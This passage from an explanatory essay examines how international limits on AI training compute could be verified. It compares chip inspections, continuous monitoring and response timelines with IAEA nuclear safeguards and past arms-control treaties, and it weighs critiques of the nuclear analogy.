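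Proving that a building complies with the rule would take more access. Suppose the owner says that the 125 servers are ordinary ones doing confidential work for a bank. If all of them contained H100s, opening one would be enough to disprove the claim. But three servers with eight H100s each would also break the rule. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those three, inspectors would have to open 79 servers chosen at random. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes this general difficulty as an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims.

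If inspectors did find the chips, the Executive Council would decide, again by consensus, whether the host had violated the agreement. A formal finding against the United States or China would therefore need that country's own vote. As a last resort, however, the draft would let a member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project attack it without the Council's advance approval. The Council would review the attack afterwards. If China blocked the inspection of its warehouse, the United States could not check what was inside before deciding whether to bomb it, but would not need anyone's permission to do so.

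## Judging whether verification is good enough

No inspection system catches every violation, so governments must decide how many violations a system may miss and how late it may detect the others. The IAEA asks whether its inspectors would discover a diversion before the material could become a bomb. Governments that limit one another's arsenals ask whether they would notice a violation big enough to harm them early enough to respond. For AI, both decisions depend mostly on how long a forbidden training run takes and how dangerous a single run would be.

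### Detecting a diversion in time

The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT calls for "timely detection" when a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, but it doesn't define "timely". A group of technical advisers proposed numbers in 1977. The IAEA adopted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

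The IAEA bases its goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion on conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. In the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary, the goal is one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, which a state could convert in one to three weeks. It is three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The agency plans for a 90 percent chance of detection where it wants high confidence and 20 percent where it accepts low confidence. It usually allows no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

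These goals allow for the possibility that a country already has secret plants ready. Where the IAEA has concluded that a country has no hidden material or activities, it can accept longer intervals.

Cochran thinks the one-month goal is too long to catch a well-prepared state in time and far too short for diplomacy. By his estimate, Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so such a state could have its bomb parts before the month was over. Diplomacy would take longer because the agency's staff would have to write a report, its board consider it, and the UN Security Council act. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. Cochran adds that tight budgets and reluctant member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require. The goals may still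 deter a government that can't be sure its secret plants will work on schedule.

The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is also weak because a state with a declared enrichment plant could expel the inspectors and use the plant to make weapon-grade uranium, a move analysts call breakout. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who estimated that a centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours of being switched to this use, while older diffusion plants took months. Inspectors would know immediately that they had been expelled, so the useful measure is how long the state would then need to produce enough material for a bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that time to at least a year. In July 2024, Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

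### A forbidden run against the clock

A declared data centre is in the same position as a declared centrifuge plant. Its chips need no conversion before a prohibited run, so inspectors have only until the run ends to discover and stop it.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, and its operator secretly starts a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 11,700 H100-days. Under a quarterly system, the operator updates the register every 90 days, and inspectors count a sample of chips on one random day each quarter. Under continuous monitoring, cameras watch the doors, and inspectors re-run 26 randomly chosen pieces of recorded work every day, or about 2,300 a quarter, and get the results at once. The table compares the two systems and also covers hidden sites that use chips taken from the data centre or chips that nobody declared.

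| Where the run takes place | H100s used | Run finished | Quarterly register and count | Continuous monitoring of declared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | 130 | Day 90 | No alarm, because no chip is missing | Even chance of an alarm by day 21; 95 percent by day 90 |
| Declared site | 1,000 | Day 12 | No alarm | Even chance by day 3; 95 percent by day 12 |
| Declared site | 100,000 | Hour 3 | No alarm | Alarm after about an hour |
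| Hidden site, chips taken from the data centre | 1,000 | Day 12 | 13 percent chance that the count comes before the run ends | Alarm on the first day, but no location |
| Hidden site, chips never declared | 1,000 | Day 12 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Hidden site, chips never declared | 130 | Day 90 | No alarm | No alarm |

The quarterly system does not help catch a run on a declared site, however accurate the count. Continuous monitoring has at least a 95 percent chance of catching such a run before it ends, whether the operator uses 130 chips or 1,000. The larger group takes up a bigger share of the work for a shorter time, and the two effects cancel out. Using more chips therefore doesn't make the run easier to hide, but it leaves others less time to react.

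The speed of the checks matters as much as their number. If inspectors re-ran the same 2,300 pieces at the end of the quarter, they would still have a 95 percent chance of finding the fraud, but a 12-day run could have ended 11 weeks earlier. These figures assume that the taps record all the traffic and that the operator has to falsify records to hide the run. Engineers have tried this kind of system only on a small scale.

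Inspectors would have a legal reason to intervene almost immediately, because the MIRI draft requires approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, a level that even 130 chips would pass within a day. At a declared site, an inspector with the power to switch off the chips could stop the run. At a hidden site, the draft's procedure could use up most of the time available. If an alarm came on day 1, the host took its full five days to reply, the Executive Council decided at once and inspectors arrived a day later, they would get there on day 7, when the run on 1,000 chips would be about 60 percent complete. This timeline assumes the inspectors knew where to go.

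Stopping a training run late also achieves less than recovering stolen plutonium. Half the plutonium needed for a bomb cannot explode, but a run stopped at 60 percent leaves a working model, though one that works less well than planned. The operator can copy the model, too. Sending a 140-gigabyte file takes under 20 minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection, and other governments could never be sure they had found every copy. Daley writes that a system which detects a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He recommends checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

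If governments needed a month to respond, as the IAEA's shortest goal would roughly allow, they could stop a hidden cluster before it reached 10²⁴ FLOP only if it had fewer than about 390 H100s. They would have to find a larger cluster before it started training. A state that openly expelled the inspectors could use a whole data centre and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours. To protect against breakout, the agreement therefore has to rely on a wide margin between its ceiling and the computing needed to train a dangerous model.

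### How large a violation matters

In arms control between nuclear powers, the size of a violation matters as well as its timing. The Carter administration promised "adequate" verification of the 1979 SALT II treaty on long-range weapons. Reagan's officials considered that lax and demanded "effective" verification. Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that this meant the United States had to be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it. Small violations could still go undetected under this standard. A few hidden missiles would hardly matter to a country that already had thousands, whereas a single bomb would transform the position of a state that had none.

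In 1983, for example, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, at a site where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The radar was years from completion, so the United States had plenty of time to object. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

Detecting a violation in time does not guarantee a useful response. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, and left the treaty in 2019. By then, according to American and NATO officials, Russia had deployed the missile. "After Detection—What?", a 1961 essay by the strategist Fred Iklé, discusses this problem.

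Measured this way, one hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably not matter much today. By mid-2025, developers had trained dozens of models with more computation, and anyone can download some of them. If governments decided that a violation becomes serious at 10²⁶ FLOP, which leading companies had passed by 2025 without producing superintelligence, a 90-day run of that size would take about 13,000 H100s instead of 130. Such a cluster would draw about 18 megawatts, and MIRI's researchers think clusters of that size are probably fairly easy to find. The same sensors and inspectors could therefore be quite good at catching runs of 10²⁶ FLOP but inadequate for runs of 10²⁴.

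The easier standard would not last. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. The research limits in the MIRI draft are meant to slow these gains, but if they failed, the verification system would become inadequate even if it worked as well as it had at the start. Governments would also have to choose their standard without knowing how much margin it gave them, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require.

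Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that choosing the standard is a political decision. Instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Muffled nuclear tests were a real possibility, for example, but opponents of a test ban assumed they would be easy to carry out, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties. Daley expects similar arguments about the size of a hidden run that monitors must detect, how quickly they must detect it and how to count a run split across several sites. Some objections will expose real defects, and others will be attempts to block an agreement by setting impossible requirements. He recommends joint tests with agreed assumptions about the cheater, disclosed funding and published uncertainty ranges.

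### What the nuclear record shows

Baker's review of nuclear verification is the main source of optimism about verifying limits on AI. He looked at the strongest widely used system for each kind of treaty: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, and the International Monitoring System. None has had a known major failure, and each detected every known attempt at a serious violation, though each faced at most a few.

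Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the NPT, but no state has acquired them while a member. Weaker safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, and inspectors also overlooked research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. However, Baker found no case in about half a century of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards, though Iraq planned to do so in 1990.

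He concludes that, with preparation, each foreseeable difficulty in verifying limits on AI training would be no worse than one faced by some nuclear arms control system that was adopted and succeeded. By preparation he means developing private ways to check chips and setting up a small verification system that governments can extend, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

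The record covers too few serious attempts to show that detection is reliable. A system that caught only 37 percent of attempts would still have a 5 percent chance of catching three out of three. Baker says that the Additional Protocol is nearly untested against secret plants. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing weapons while the protocol applied. Inspectors there found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, at least some of which they had learned about from other governments. The IAEA can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

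Baker also thinks few violations have remained secret, partly because a state usually builds a bomb to deter others or gain prestige, which requires others to know about it. This reasoning doesn't apply well to AI. A government that had secretly trained a superior model could use it for hacking, research or planning without telling anyone.

His conclusion covers training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He assumed a violation that would last a year, while the MIRI ceiling requires inspectors to catch 130 chips within 90 days. Starting with a weak system and repairing it is also riskier for AI. After the 1991 discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's board took six years to approve the Additional Protocol, and each state then had to accept it separately. If one undetected run could produce superintelligence, as MIRI's researchers fear, governments might not be able to learn from a failure.

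### The case against the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison. Several experts on nuclear weapons think the comparison misleads people.

Ankit Panda's objection is about what inspectors can count. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he writes that physics largely determines how much uranium or plutonium is dangerous, while what a given amount of computing can achieve also depends on data, training methods and model design. Governments have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes, but private companies make and own most AI chips. Panda thinks it will be hard to find an AI equivalent of the NPT's bargain that suits countries in the lead, those close behind and those with little.

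He also doubts that AI will have a "Hiroshima moment" that convinces everyone at once. Even the first Soviet test in 1949 did not convince everyone. American aircraft collected radioactive debris, but some analysts questioned whether it came from a bomb, and President Truman seemed to remain unconvinced for years. Evidence of an AI breakthrough would be easier to dismiss, so inspectors could detect a violation in time and still fail to persuade their governments to act.

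In the notes to their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, Panda and Christopher LaRoche, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, describe governing AI at home as harder and more urgent than building international frameworks (LaRoche and Panda, 2026). An agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on companies obeying their own governments, and the United States has so far relied largely on voluntary promises.

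Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving individuals enormous responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model. The harm from a model comes later, however, when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's claim that such a release has "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world. An agreement that verifies only training limits would not prevent this harm, because a run could comply with every limit and still produce a model that criminals use for cyberattacks.

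AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes furthest. It compares the non-proliferation system to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The article argues that this is true of plutonium and enriched uranium but not of chips, because smugglers have moved many chips to China, the few companies that dominate production will eventually have rivals, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. It adds that AI has many more civilian uses than nuclear technology, and that its military value rises gradually, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. The article recommends instead setting standards through bodies like those that regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

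The last objection is that there may not be enough time to build a verification system. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development that competitors could verify, but warned that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. "We don't have that long," the company wrote. It added that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer who kept going in secret could gain the lead. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a reply for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) argues that the company still understated the problem because it never mentioned China. Goldstein expects Beijing to refuse a pause while it is trying to overtake the United States.

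### How strong the objections are

The argument about time is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's example of a slow system was the INF Treaty, but although the political agreement took years, inspectors started work in July 1988, less than seven months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. Engineers built most of the test-ban network without waiting for the test-ban treaty to take force. The scientists who designed the network, an international Group of Scientific Experts, began work in 1976, during the Cold War, and ran three worldwide trials of their methods before the treaty opened for signature in 1996.

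That history also supports Anthropic's worry, because the preparation took 20 years and the network is still incomplete. Daley thinks AI experts would have to work in much shorter cycles and could start with unofficial or separate national exercises. The chips may change faster than any group could test them.

Trust is less of an obstacle than Anthropic suggests. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* points out that American inspectors X-rayed containers leaving a Soviet missile factory because neither government trusted the other. Secrecy is a harder problem. An essay in Lawfare relies on cryptographic proofs to address it, but these would help only at declared sites.

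Panda is correct that no physical law fixes a dangerous amount of computing, but the quantities of nuclear material the IAEA uses are also partly conventions, and critics have argued for decades that some are several times too high. Chip production is now concentrated enough for governments to control much of it. AI Frontiers is right that this advantage is temporary, so governments that want limits have a reason to use it early.

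Verification is easier if, as AI Frontiers argues, each increase in computing brings only a modest advantage. A country that cheats a little then gains little, and inspectors can miss small runs without much harm. A single missed run would be disastrous only if it gave a sudden and lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb. The article accepts that superintelligence might provide such an advantage but calls the idea unproven. People who disagree about how strict verification must be are therefore often disagreeing about superintelligence.

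Other people would start with something easier to check. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 doubted that anyone could build a full equivalent of the non-proliferation system, and suggested voluntary commitments, regular exchanges between specialists and small areas of agreement. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage suggests minimum safety and security standards, with audits of everyone who has very large amounts of computing power. These standards would reassure each side that the other was not being reckless, but they would let development continue, so they wouldn't satisfy people who think superintelligence itself is the danger.

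Panda and McKeon criticise much of the nuclear comparison but think the history of nuclear verification is worth learning from. They advise against judging verification by the worst case alone. Governments can never entirely ignore the worst case when a technology is dangerous enough, which is why American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But such fears can lead to war, as they did in Iraq. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and the inspectors turned out to be right.

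MIRI's researchers could reply that the worst case they fear is human extinction, so even a small chance of missing a violation matters. This is a good reason to want strong checks, but it does not show that weak checks are worse than none. Without an agreement, companies could train models of any size in the open. A secret project would also have to hide its experiments and several training runs. If each of five runs had an independent 30 percent chance of discovery, the project would have an 83 percent chance of being caught. The danger of weak checks is that honest countries could slow down while a cheat overtook them. A government that feared this might refuse to sign, or might keep a secret project of its own.
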